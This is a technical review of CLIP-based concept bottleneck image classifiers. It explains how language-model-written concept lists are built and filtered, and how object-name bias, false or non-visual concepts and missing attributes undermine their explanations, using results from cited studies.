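# Object names, false concepts and missing attributes in CLIP-based concept sets

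## What a CLIP-based concept bottleneck is and what its explanations claim

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that first scores an image against each phrase on a fixed list, such as "yellow legs" or "white belly", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. The phrases are called concepts, the list is the concept set, and the layer that turns scores into a class is the final classifier. Because the final classifier has no other input, a person can see which concepts pushed a prediction up or down, and this serves as the explanation. In many recent versions, a language model writes the phrases, and CLIP, a model trained on image-caption pairs, scores them against the image. Researchers have found that phrases in these lists often name the object instead of describing it, that some are false or describe things that can't be seen, and that attributes that matter are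 missing.

### Labels from people, then scores from CLIP

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named these classifiers in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), though the two-stage idea is older. One of their models graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical findings, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another identified 200 bird species from 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. People had labelled the concepts in both datasets, and the models were trained to predict those labels. Koh and colleagues could therefore measure concept accuracy, which is how often the concept scores agree with the human labels. The average error on the bird attributes was about 3 percent. Concept accuracy mattered to them because they wanted people to be able to correct individual scores. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that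 score and see how the grade changes. They warned that such corrections could not be expected to have a meaningful effect if concept accuracy was low.

The raw annotations of the bird images were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows were annotated as having black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. A photograph of a bird whose legs are underwater therefore still has a label for leg colour.

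Labelling was also the obstacle to wider use. The bird dataset has about 5,900 training images, each annotated for 312 attributes, which comes to about 1.8 million judgements. Few tasks have that many labels. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) cites this labelling effort, and the accuracy that labelled bottlenecks often lost compared with ordinary networks, as reasons for doing without labels. It uses GPT-3, a language model, to propose the phrases and CLIP in place of the human annotators. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) makes the same substitution for much the same reasons. Removing the labels also removed the direct check on whether a score measures what its phrase describes.

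CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for texts. Each turns its input into an embedding, a long vector of numbers, and both kinds of embedding lie in one space. The training task, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes it, is to predict which caption goes with which image, over 400 million pairs. After training, an image and a fitting text point in similar directions, and the cosine similarity of their embeddings u and v measures how similar:

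sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP learns from whole captions, without labels for single attributes. A caption can fit its image for many reasons, and an obvious one is that it names the object.

Raw similarities also fall in a narrow range. For one bird photograph in Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, the eight highest phrase scores range from 0.282 to 0.294. Builders therefore usually standardise the scores, so that each concept has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training images. A standardised score of 1.5 for "yellow legs" means that the image's similarity to that phrase is 1.5 standard deviations above the training average, which is not the probability that the legs are yellow.

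### From scores to a prediction

In the notation of Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*, the score of concept i is

aᵢ = sim(image, promptᵢ)

where promptᵢ is the exact text that CLIP receives for that concept, with or without a class name in it. The final classifier has one weight wᵢⱼ for each pair of concept i and class j, and it computes

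score of class j = Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢⱼ

often with a constant added for each class. The model predicts the class with the highest score. Training on images with known classes sets the weights. A large positive wᵢⱼ makes concept i strong evidence for class j, and a weight near zero makes it irrelevant. Since the class score is a plain sum, the contribution of one concept to one prediction is its own term in that sum, aᵢ wᵢⱼ.

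Published models vary this recipe in ways that change how a person should read the result. Oikarinen and colleagues train an extra layer on top of an existing network so that its outputs imitate CLIP's scores. They keep the weights sparse, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class even when the list has thousands of concepts. Yang and colleagues use CLIP's scores directly but pass the weights through a softmax function, which makes every weight positive. Zang and colleagues describe a simpler rule in earlier work for cases with no training images. It assigns each class its own phrases, puts the class name into the prompts, and averages the scores.

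An example with made-up numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the image is a photograph of a gull, the list has three concepts, and the model must choose between two classes.

| Concept | Standardised score | Weight for California gull | Contribution | Weight for common tern | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow legs" | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.80 | −0.4 | −0.60 |
| "white belly" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
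| "black cap" | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.60 | 1.1 | −1.10 |
| Class score | | | 2.80 | | −1.38 |

The model predicts California gull. Its explanation ranks the contributions to that class: yellow legs (1.80), no black cap (0.60), white belly (0.40). "No black cap" appears because a negative score times a negative weight gives a positive contribution. Oikarinen and colleagues display such terms as "NOT" followed by the concept. In one of their examples, a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributes most, and the low score for "a rosy breast" adds to the model's confidence.

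Ranking concepts by their contribution to the winning class can mislead, even when every number is shown. "White belly" adds 0.40 to the gull's score, but it also adds 0.32 to the tern's, so it accounts for only 0.08 of the 4.18-point gap between them. Explaining why the model chose gull over tern requires comparing each concept's contributions to both classes, and the usual bar chart shows only those to the winning class.

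### What a reader has to accept

Anyone who accepts "California gull, because of its yellow legs, white belly and lack of a black cap" as the reason for the prediction accepts four claims. The first is that the bird in this photograph has the attributes described. The second is that the numbers measure those attributes, so the 1.5 for yellow legs would fall if the legs were pink. The third is that the prediction depends on the attributes, with the classifier using each number as a measure of what its phrase describes. The fourth is that the list omits nothing important, such as a mark on the bill that would be enough for a birder to identify the species.

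The model's design guarantees much less than its explanations claim. Yang and colleagues describe their classifier as interpretable by design, and Oikarinen and colleagues point out that their explanations are not approximations, unlike those of many methods that explain a network after the fact. Both are right about the arithmetic, since the contributions do add up to the class score. But the final classifier handles only numbers. Swapping the labels "yellow legs" and "white belly" in the table after training would change the explanation but leave every score, weight and prediction the same.

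High class accuracy does not show that a model's concepts are meaningful. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that a bottleneck of random, meaningless scores can classify competitively. This is possible because enough random combinations of a network's image features preserve the information in those features, and the classifier can recover it.

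A faithful explanation, then, has to meet two conditions: its concept scores track the named attributes, and its prediction depends on those scores in that meaning. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the scoring condition a formal version. Let f(x) be the features that a fixed network computes for image x, let π be the step that turns features into concept scores, and let c be the true concept values. They define π as faithful if it minimises the expected loss

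E[L(π(f(x)), c)]

over images from the task at hand, where the loss L grows as the scores depart from the truth. A projection that meets this definition recovers the expected value of each concept given the image.

The definition does not specify whether c describes the species or the photograph. For the gull in deep water, a high score for "yellow legs" is correct if c holds species-level labels, as in the bird data of Koh and colleagues, even though the model can only have inferred it from the rest of the bird. If c records what the photograph shows, the same score is an error. This stricter reading seems right for explanations, because a person who reads "yellow legs" beside a picture will look for legs. Evaluating against species-level labels is therefore a weaker test.

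The condition on the prediction can fail through leakage, in which the concept scores carry class information that the concepts' stated meanings do not. Suppose the "white belly" score were slightly higher for gulls than for terns with equally white bellies, because it partly reflected the bird's general build. The classifier could use that difference, and the explanation would attribute the effect to the belly. Schmalwasser and colleagues rightly separate leakage from their own topic, since scores can fail to track their attributes even without leakage.

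### Where the three defects strike

The three defects each undermine a different part of what the reader accepts from an explanation. Selvaraj and colleagues list all three in their review of earlier work. They cite Zang and colleagues for concept prompts "biased towards object names"; *Cross-Modality Image Interpretation via Concept Decomposition Vector of Visual-Language Models* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) for concepts that are "nonfactual or irrelevant"; and *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) for insufficient coverage.

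Object-name bias is the tendency of a concept prompt to score high because it names or implies the object, whatever attribute it mentions. This undermines the claim that the score measures the attribute. If the prompt behind the 1.5 in the table had been "California gull, which has yellow legs", the score might come entirely from the words "California gull". Zang and colleagues give a real case with a gull photograph, where CLIP still gave higher scores to prompts with the right class name after they had shuffled the descriptions at random. The explanation is then nearly circular, since it amounts to identifying the bird as a California gull because it looks like one.

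Nonfactual and non-visual concepts undermine the claim that the attribute is in the image. A nonfactual concept is false of the class or image it helps to explain. A non-visual concept, such as "nocturnal", may be true, but no image could show it. Checking concepts against a bird guide would therefore remove "black cap" from a description of the California gull but leave "nocturnal" in the entry for an owl. Selvaraj and colleagues use the broader term "irrelevant", which also covers concepts that are true and visible but have no bearing on the class. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, still count non-visual concepts and unreliable relevance among the limitations of existing models.

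Missing attributes undermine the claim that nothing important is left out. Shang and colleagues call this requirement completeness, and doubt that people or language models can meet it by writing lists, since descriptions in language never capture everything an image shows. They also want concepts to be pure and precise. A pure concept names one simple property. "Small, black insect with six legs" is not pure, because its single score doesn't show whether the size, the colour or the legs produced it. A precise concept is one that both people and CLIP can understand, which may not be true of "perennial". In judging explanations, precision more commonly means the share of the concepts shown that people judge to describe the image. Its counterpart, thoroughness, is the share of the important visible attributes that the explanation includes.

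### A bad list or a bad score

All three defects are usually blamed on the concept list, but a good list does not guarantee good scores. "Yellow legs" is visible, easy to check and true of the California gull, but CLIP may still give it a high score for a gull with pink legs. Selvaraj and colleagues isolated this problem by using expert-defined attributes, and found that CLIP's scores often disagreed with the human labels even though the classifier built on those scores did well. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) calls the problem "concept unfaithfulness" and cites work that found that concepts absent from an image but suggested by its content score about as high as concepts that are present.

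Oikarinen and colleagues found both kinds of fault among their own model's mistakes on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For one image of a strainer, the model predicted a poke bonnet, a type of hat. The concept "a hat" had a standardised score of 2.70, and setting it to zero corrected the prediction. The concept itself was sound, so rewriting the list would not have helped. The other kind of fault arose with two species of snake. Telling them apart may require fine patterns that are hard to put into words, so the model can lack the information it needs even when every score is right. In other errors, the scores looked correct and a weight in the final classifier was at fault.

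Object-name bias involves both the concept list and the score. The list-maker chooses the wording of the prompt, but the bias appears in the score, and removing the object name does not necessarily correct it. When Zang and colleagues removed the class name from the prompts for their gull example, the phrases that CLIP ranked highest were either non-visual or wrong.

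## How concept sets are generated and filtered

The usual way to build a concept set starts with only the class names. Three papers established this approach. Oikarinen and colleagues introduced Label-free CBM, Yang and colleagues introduced LaBo, and *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method now known as LM4CV. All three methods give GPT-3 a class name and collect descriptors, the phrases it writes about that class.

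GPT-3 generates descriptors without seeing an image, so a descriptor can be false or describe something a photo doesn't show, such as a bird's breeding range. A descriptor can also restate the class name in other words, and GPT-3 may omit the one mark that separates two similar species. The methods differ mainly in how they then filter the descriptors.

### Label-free CBM: three prompts and five filters

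For each class, Oikarinen and colleagues send GPT-3 three prompts. For a goldfish, these would be "List the most important features for recognizing something as a goldfish", "List the things most commonly seen around a goldfish" and "Give superclasses for the word goldfish". They give GPT-3 two sample answers to show the format, and run each prompt twice because the output varies.

The superclass prompt is a direct request for object names, so it is probably the source of "vehicle" and "animal" in the first list for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten everyday classes. The prompt about surroundings probably produced "a road" and "the sea". A person can check for these in a picture, but they describe the setting, not the object. For the 200 bird species, Oikarinen and colleagues used only the prompt about features. The final bird list has 211 concepts, only slightly more than one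 per species, although species can share concepts.

Five filters then run in a fixed order. The CIFAR-10 list starts with 177 phrases, and the paper prints every phrase that each filter removed:

| Filter | Removes a phrase if | Examples removed from the CIFAR-10 list | Phrases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Similarity to class names | its similarity to any class name exceeds 0.85 | "a car", "vehicle", "animal", "truck driver" | 164 |
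| Duplicates | its similarity to a phrase already on the list exceeds 0.9 | "4 wheels", "a large, muscular body" | 154 |
| Weak CLIP activation | its five highest CLIP scores on the training images average below a cut-off | "legs", "long legs", "windows all around" | 147 |
| Failed projection | the trained concept score matches CLIP's score by less than 0.45 | "a wheel", "a bed", "a coffee mug" | 142 |

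Both similarity filters compare only texts, combining cosine similarities from CLIP's text encoder and a separate sentence encoder. The cut-off for CLIP activation is 0.25 for CIFAR-10, 0.26 for the bird dataset and 0.28 for ImageNet.

The filters work especially well for the class "automobile". Without them, the three largest weights for that class belong to "cars", "car" and "a car", which makes the explanation circular. The filters remove the class name and its near-copies, so the largest weights belong instead to "four wheels" and "a steering wheel", which a person can look for.

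Text-similarity filters are less reliable when a phrase contains only part of the object's name. "A poodle" remained in the ImageNet list, although the dataset has separate classes for toy and miniature poodles, and it contributes to a prediction of "miniature poodle". A stricter threshold would not solve this. "A red head" repeats half the name of the red-headed woodpecker, but it is also a real attribute of the bird and a good reason for the prediction. Text similarity cannot separate the two cases because it measures closeness in meaning, not whether a phrase names an object or describes it.

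None of the five filters checks whether a phrase is true of its class. The activation filter comes closest, but it requires only five high-scoring images from anywhere in the training set. If GPT-3 wrote "black cap" for the California gull, the phrase could pass because of photographs of terns. Non-visual phrases can pass in the same way. The model for Places365, a dataset of scenes, gives "good acoustics" a visible share of the weight for one of its classes, alongside "an orchestra" and "rows of seats for legislators". The phrase presumably passed the filter because CLIP scores it high on pictures of halls.

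The filters also create gaps. The activation filter removes concepts that CLIP fails to detect in the training images, whether or not they are there. Oikarinen and colleagues describe it as removing concepts that are absent from the training data, but it removed "legs" and "long legs" from a dataset that includes horses and deer. They note that CLIP's scores run low on such small images. The length filter removed the white spots that some deer have, because a remark GPT-3 added in brackets made the phrase too long. The duplicate filter kept "a large body" and discarded the more informative "a large, muscular body". Anyone who builds a list this way should read the discarded phrases as well as the surviving ones.

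The last filter runs after training. It measures how well each output of the model's extra layer imitates CLIP's scores on images held out from training. Let q be the layer's scores for one concept across those images and p CLIP's scores for the same concept, both standardised. The measure is

sim(p, q) = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖)

where the cube applies to each entry and gives the highest-scoring images more influence. A value below 0.45 removes the concept. This catches concepts that the layer could not learn to copy. It cannot catch CLIP's own mistakes, since an output that faithfully copies a wrong score passes.

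Classification accuracy is almost no help in setting the filter thresholds. The CIFAR-10 model classifies 86.26 percent of images correctly with all five filters and 86.56 percent with none. Oikarinen and colleagues did not expect a large difference, since they meant the filters to make explanations more readable and the model smaller. They chose most of the values by trial and error. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adapts the procedure to chest X-rays with a limit of 50 characters and a threshold of 0.9 for class names. Builders should expect to reset these values, since they are only conventions.

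### LaBo: many sentences, then a selection

Yang and colleagues collect far more text for LaBo, using five prompts to get 500 sentences per class from GPT-3. The prompts ask what the class looks like and about its appearance, colour, pattern and shape. For specialised datasets, they add the general category to the class name, because without it GPT-3 wrote about birds when asked about the flower called bird of paradise. T5, a smaller language model trained on hand-made examples, then splits the sentences into phrases, so that "The hen is brown and has a white chest" becomes "brown" and "white chest".

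Splitting should make concepts purer, but it often leaves several attributes in one concept. For example, the finished list for the white pelican still includes "large, white bird with black wingtips" as a single concept.

The next step removes class names by matching strings. It replaces a class name with the general category, so "leaves of the orange dahlia are long and narrow" becomes "leaves of the flower are long and narrow". If the words of a name appear in another order, as in "a cake made of carrot", the whole phrase is deleted. The replacement can produce odd phrases, such as "great tool for pounding object" for "hammer", where "object" probably replaced "nail", another class in the dataset.

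String matching is stricter than a similarity threshold about exact class names, but it removes nothing else. It removes "California gull" but keeps any other phrase that describes only a California gull. It also keeps the names of objects outside the class list, such as "swan" in "long neck and bill make it look like a giant swan", another concept for the white pelican.

LaBo then selects a fixed number of phrases per class, 50 by default, which gives 10,000 for the birds. Let S be the candidate phrases for one class and C the subset to keep. The method looks for the C that maximises

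F(C) = α · Σ_{c∈C} D(c) + β · Σ_{s∈S} max_{c∈C} φ(s, c)

The first sum measures discriminability and the second measures coverage, with α and β setting their relative weight. The function is submodular, so each added phrase helps less the more phrases the set already has. Because of this, simply adding the best remaining phrase one at a time produces a set whose score is within a known factor of the best possible.

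Discriminability measures how unevenly a phrase fits the classes. Let Sim(y, c) be the average CLIP similarity between phrase c and the training images of class y. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives shares that add up to 1:

p(y|c) = Sim(y, c) / Σ_{y′} Sim(y′, c)

D(c) = Σ_y p(y|c) log p(y|c)

D is the negative of the entropy, so it is highest when one class accounts for most of the total similarity. With three classes, a phrase with average similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.25 has a D of about −1.095, while a phrase that fits all three equally has a D of −1.099. CLIP's similarities vary so little that the differences in D are tiny, which probably explains why the tuned values of α start at ten million.

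This preference gives some good concepts low scores. "White belly" is a visible and accurate description of some birds, but it gets a low D because many birds have one. A phrase that names or implies a single species gets a high D, so the selection favours the phrases most likely to have object-name bias. D also sums over all classes alike, without rewarding a phrase for fitting the class it came from. A false phrase that fits one other class well can therefore score as high as a true one, even though Yang and colleagues intend D to favour phrases that match the images of their own class and few others.

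The coverage term uses φ(s, c), the cosine similarity between the CLIP text embeddings of two phrases. For each candidate s, it takes the similarity to the closest phrase in the selection C, then sums these values over all candidates. A selection with nothing close to "yellow legs" scores lower if "yellow legs" was a candidate, but not if GPT-3 never mentioned the legs. The term therefore measures coverage of what GPT-3 wrote, including its errors, rather than coverage of the bird's actual attributes. On ImageNet the tuned weight β was zero, so the term had no effect.

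False and non-visual concepts can survive filtering. For the barberton daisy, which the flower dataset spells "barbeton daisy", the three most heavily weighted concepts are "scientific name for the flower is taraxacum officinal", "named after the city of barberton" and "member of the daisy family". The first is both non-visual and false, because Taraxacum officinale is the dandelion. The second contains part of the flower's name, but the string filter missed it because it searches only for the full class name as the dataset spells it. The third gives only the flower's family. None of the three mentions a petal or a colour. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3's knowledge of this dataset is largely non-visual. Other classes have better concepts. For example, the horned lark has "black line running through yellow face", a visible feature that a birder could use.

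The selection helps most when training images are scarce. With one image per class, accuracy averages 63.0 percent across the datasets, compared with 59.2 percent for a random choice of candidates. With all the training images, the averages are 85.7 and 85.1 percent.

### LM4CV: a short list for the whole dataset

Yan and colleagues set out to find a list of concepts short enough to inspect, because 10,000 are too many to read. They prompt for "useful visual features" that distinguish a class "in a photo", which discourages non-visual answers. For datasets whose classes fall into groups, they also use a second prompt to list the members of a group, such as beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale, and ask what distinguishes them. This is a sensible way to draw out the attributes that separate similar classes.

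Small changes to the wording of the question have little effect on accuracy. With eight concepts for the birds, three versions of the question give accuracies between 30 and 33 percent. Asking for "useless" features lowers accuracy to 20 percent.

The selection doesn't rate descriptors one by one. It begins with K adjustable vectors in CLIP's embedding space, where K is the length of the list, and trains them together with a classifier so that they separate the classes as well as possible. The training loss is

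L = L_ce + λ Σ_j d(E_j)

where L_ce is the classification error and d(E_j) is the Mahalanobis distance of the j-th vector from the descriptors' embeddings. This distance takes into account how widely the embeddings spread in each direction, and the penalty keeps the vectors where real phrases lie. After training, each vector takes the unused descriptor whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it:

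T_j* = argmax_i cos(T_i, E_j)

With 32 concepts for 200 bird species, the resulting classifier labels 60.3 percent of images correctly, compared with 40.6 percent for 32 random descriptors. LaBo needs 200 concepts to reach 60.9 percent in the same comparison. Crowdworkers noticed less of a difference. When they compared four selected concepts for CIFAR-10 with four random ones, they preferred the selected set in 32 percent of votes and the random set in 19 percent, and called the rest a tie.

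The procedure has no filter for object names, and the printed lists contain several. The bird list includes "male mallards have a green head, yellow beak and white neck ring", and the mallard is one of the 200 species. Another entry describes a tail "shorter than other pelican species". The CIFAR-10 list includes both "four wheels" and "four-wheeled vehicle", though Label-free CBM had removed "vehicle" as too close to "automobile".

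The procedure also doesn't check whether the concepts are true of the classes they describe. When Yan and colleagues chose the 32 bird concepts from descriptors written for ImageNet's classes instead, accuracy was practically unchanged at 60.4 percent. The search picks phrases whose embeddings help separate the images, regardless of which class GPT-3 wrote them for.

The most obvious problem with a short list is that it leaves gaps. Six of the 32 bird concepts include a white throat, but none includes the colour of the legs, so "yellow legs" cannot appear on the list a reader sees, even when the photograph shows them clearly. The rule against choosing the same phrase twice doesn't stop near-copies, and a classifier may well use several slightly different scores for white throats.

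### Their place in later work

These methods remain the standard starting point, and later papers reuse their prompts, filters and even finished lists. *CI-CBM* (2026), which adds classes to a model over time, queries GPT-3 twice with each Label-free CBM prompt and keeps the 0.9 threshold for duplicates. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) moves to GPT-4 and drops the superclass prompt, but keeps the filters for length, class names and CLIP activation. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), similar filtering reduces the average number of concepts per class on CIFAR-100 from 26 to 17.

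LaBo's public files have also been reused. *Chat-CBM* (2025) takes concepts from them, and *Concept Flow Models* (2026) uses them to compare itself with earlier models and describes them as high-quality and curated. The barberton daisy example suggests more caution. An error in a published list passes into every model that reuses it, and comparing models that share the list will not reveal it. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) did check the Label-free CBM lists it reused for the CIFAR datasets, found them redundant and noisy, and shortened them with LaBo's selection method.

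The general design is also still in use. A table of CLIP-based models in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) lists "LLM & Selection" as the concept source for most entries, including two from 2026. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) includes all three methods among its representative examples of those that fix their concepts before training. Other methods now derive concepts from images or from a model's internal features.

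In *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models*, Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025) use all three methods as baselines, with the released concept lists. They find LaBo's list redundant, because LaBo ignores concepts that classes share, and LM4CV's list insufficient. Their method keeps LM4CV's search but adds a check that the founding methods lack. For every pair of concept and class, GPT-4o judges whether the concept is a critical feature, occasionally present or unrelated. A concept judged unrelated can no longer count in favour of that class.

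Without this check, the interpretability score on CIFAR-100 falls from 79 to 40 percent, while accuracy rises from 74.6 to 77.0 percent, evidently because the classifier benefits from concepts that GPT-4o marked as false for the class. But the interpretability score is based on another language model, GPT-4-turbo, which answers multiple-choice questions about the concepts without being given a photograph. Part of the check's gain in interpretability may therefore reflect agreement between two closely related models. The check also applies to classes, not single images, so it would still accept "yellow legs" for a photograph of a gull whose legs are hidden by deep water.

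## Testing whether object names do the work

A prompt such as "California gull, which has yellow legs" may score high because it mentions the legs or because it names the species. To find out which, researchers change the prompt in steps, keeping the images and model the same, and record which steps lower accuracy.

These tests answer a claim by Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*. Their classifier is the untrained kind that averages the scores of each class's own prompts, with the class name in every prompt. For an image x and a class c with descriptors D(c) from GPT-3, the class score is

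s(c, x) = (1/|D(c)|) Σ_{d∈D(c)} φ(d, x)

where φ(d, x) is CLIP's similarity between the image and the prompt for descriptor d. Menon and Vondrick call this model "explainable by construction", because every prediction comes from descriptor scores that a person can look up. If the model labels an image a tiger, they argue, a reader can tell that the stripes were the reason and not the tail. They also report better accuracy than with class names alone, for example 75.0 against 71.6 percent on ImageNet with one of the larger CLIP models.

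But every term in that average contains the word "tiger", so the average could be high even if the stripes contribute nothing. Menon and Vondrick sensibly kept the name because descriptors are often relative to their class. For example, a mouse's "long tail" is shorter than an elephant's "short tail".

### Four versions of the same prompt

The test classifies the same images with four sets of prompts, shown here for the California gull:

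- the name with the class's own descriptors: "California gull, which has yellow legs"
- the name with shuffled descriptors: "California gull, which has a black cap"
- the name alone: "California gull"
- the descriptors alone: "yellow legs"

In each version, the predicted class is the one with the highest average similarity. Comparing the gull's own descriptors with the name alone gives the total gain from adding descriptors. Comparing them with the shuffled ones shows how much of that gain depends on the descriptors fitting their class. The accuracy of the descriptors alone should be compared with chance, which is one divided by the number of classes.

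Zang and colleagues ran all four versions on nine datasets with ViT-L/14, the CLIP model also used for the ImageNet figures above. The chance levels below follow from the class counts they list. All values except the counts are percentages.

| Dataset | Classes | Chance | Name + own descriptors | Name + shuffled descriptors | Name alone | Descriptors alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.1 | 75.0 | 70.1 | 71.6 | 22.1 |
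| Food-101 | 101 | 1.0 | 92.4 | 91.6 | 91.8 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.0 | 77.7 | 75.4 | 75.9 | 30.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0 | 96.6 | 95.0 | 96.2 | 70.7 |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 0.5 | 63.5 | 62.1 | 63.1 | 5.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 1.0 | 78.9 | 78.7 | 77.4 | 7.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 0.5 | 77.6 | 76.5 | 77.3 | 3.2 |
| Aircraft | 102 | 1.0 | 37.4 | 36.0 | 36.1 | 1.6 |
| Oxford Pets | 37 | 2.7 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 6.4 |

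Removing the name lowers accuracy far more than any other change. For the birds, accuracy drops from 63.5 to 5.3 percent without the name, but by only 1.4 points when each species is given the wrong descriptors. So when an explanation from this model includes "yellow legs", the score's predictive power comes mostly from the species name before it.

Zang and colleagues describe the effect of random descriptors as minimal. That is fair for eight of the datasets, where shuffling the descriptors lowers accuracy by at most 2.3 points and makes no difference on Oxford Pets. It is less fair for ImageNet, where shuffling lowers accuracy by 4.9 points. Compared with the name alone, the right descriptors raise ImageNet accuracy by 3.4 points and the wrong ones lower it by 1.5, so the descriptors evidently have some influence on the prediction.

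In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with ResNet-50, a weaker CLIP image encoder than ViT-L/14, and found the same collapse. On ImageNet, the name alone gives 55.3 percent, the name with descriptors 59.5, and the descriptors alone 15.5. These figures are not comparable with those for ViT-L/14, but the proportions are similar. Descriptors alone keep about 26 percent of the accuracy of name and descriptors together with ResNet-50, and about 29 percent with ViT-L/14. The collapse also occurs on four variants of ImageNet with harder or unusual pictures, including one of sketches.

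Adding descriptors to the class names raises accuracy on the sketches from 31.6 to 33.8 percent, even though some descriptors don't fit the images. GPT-3 describes strawberries as red, for example, but every strawberry in the sketch collection is a colourless line drawing. Gare and colleagues argue that such descriptors count against the right class. Some of the gain may come from descriptors of shape, and some from averaging several prompts per class instead of relying on one, whatever the extra words mean.

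### Why random words match descriptors in one test and not in another

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested that possibility by keeping the class names and replacing GPT-3's descriptors with random words and strings of characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m". Over eight datasets, with a smaller CLIP model, accuracy averaged 57.3 percent with names alone, 58.56 percent with GPT-3's descriptors and 58.57 percent with the random text. With ViT-L/14, accuracy averaged 69.1 percent with the descriptors and 69.0 percent with the random text.

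This seems to contradict the 4.9 points that shuffling cost on ImageNet. The two controls differ, however, in whether the added text favours some classes over others. Roth and colleagues ran several further controls that make the difference visible. These are their results with ViT-L/14, in percent:

| Text added to the class name | ImageNet | CUB (birds) | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 62.2 | 52.9 |
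| The class's own descriptors | 75.3 | 63.5 | 56.6 |
| Random words and characters | 75.3 | 64.2 | 53.9 |
| One random set of descriptors, the same for every class | 75.1 | 64.2 | 55.2 |
| A separate random set for each class | 73.9 | 63.8 | 52.8 |
| A separate random set for each class, five times as large | 75.1 | 64.3 | 55.3 |
| The full descriptor list of another class | 72.1 | 63.6 | 49.8 |

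A simplified model accounts for the pattern on ImageNet. Suppose that the similarity between an image and a prompt were the sum of two parts, n_c for how well the image fits the class name and t_d for how well it fits the descriptor. The class score would then be

s(c, x) ≈ n_c + (1/|D(c)|) Σ_{d∈D(c)} t_d

If every class has the same descriptors, the second part is the same for every class and cannot change which one scores highest. If the classes swap lists, the second part favours the wrong class. For example, a photograph of a goldfish matches "orange scales" well, so the school bus scores higher if that descriptor is now on its list. Separate random sets reduce accuracy less because their errors are less systematic. These errors average out in larger sets, which explains why accuracy recovers from 73.9 to 75.1 percent when the random sets are five times as large.

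CLIP's text encoder doesn't really add words up this way, and the simple model cannot explain why meaningless text improves on the name alone. Roth and colleagues attribute the improvement to averaging many wordings around the same name, which gives a steadier estimate of where the class lies in CLIP's space. They also tried adding random noise directly to the class embeddings and found no notable benefit, so the variation apparently has to pass through the text encoder.

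Swapping lists lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.2 points for Roth and colleagues and 4.9 for Zang and colleagues, probably because of the wording around the class name. Roth and colleagues put "A photo of a" before it in all their prompts, and their accuracy with names alone was 73.4 percent, compared with 71.6 for Zang and colleagues. Relative to these baselines, the wrong descriptors lowered accuracy by almost the same amount in both studies, 1.3 and 1.5 points, but the right descriptors raised it by 1.9 points for Roth and colleagues and 3.4 for Zang and colleagues. So a better template, without any descriptors, may provide nearly half of the improvement that Menon and Vondrick reported for this model on ImageNet.

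For birds, replacing a species' descriptors with another's makes almost no difference. A species' own list gives 63.5 percent, another bird's list gives 63.6, and one random list shared by all species does slightly better than either. The lists may be so alike that swapping them changes little, or CLIP may not pick up the differences once the species name is in the prompt. Either would weaken the explanation, because the descriptors shown beside the photograph could belong to another species without affecting the result.

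Textures are the clearest exception in the table. The class's own descriptors beat the random words by 2.7 points and another class's list by 6.8, so the descriptors' meaning evidently matters there. Roth and colleagues also found that combining random text with GPT-3's descriptors works slightly better than random text alone, averaging 69.5 percent against 69.0. They conclude that the descriptors have an effect of their own, but that the gain comes mainly from averaging over prompts.

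Another variation scored each class by its single best-matching descriptor instead of the average, which should have helped if the descriptors were good evidence. Accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 56.1 to 54.7 percent, slightly below the 55.0 percent for names alone. This is weaker evidence against the descriptors than it looks, because taking the maximum, unlike averaging, also rewards a chance match with one badly worded phrase.

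### Names inside the concepts

These experiments concern prompts with the class name built in. LaBo and Label-free CBM score phrases from a list without putting the name of the class in front, so there is no such name to remove. Object names can still affect their scores, either because a phrase on the list contains one or because the phrase implies the object without naming it. Each form of the bias needs its own check:

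| Where the object enters | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt around the concept | "California gull, which has yellow legs" | Remove or keep the name, and shuffle the descriptors |
| In the wording of the concept | "four-limbed primate", for a lemur | Read the list and look for class, family and brand names |
| Implied by the concept | "trunk and tusks", for an elephant | Score images in which the object and the attribute occur separately |

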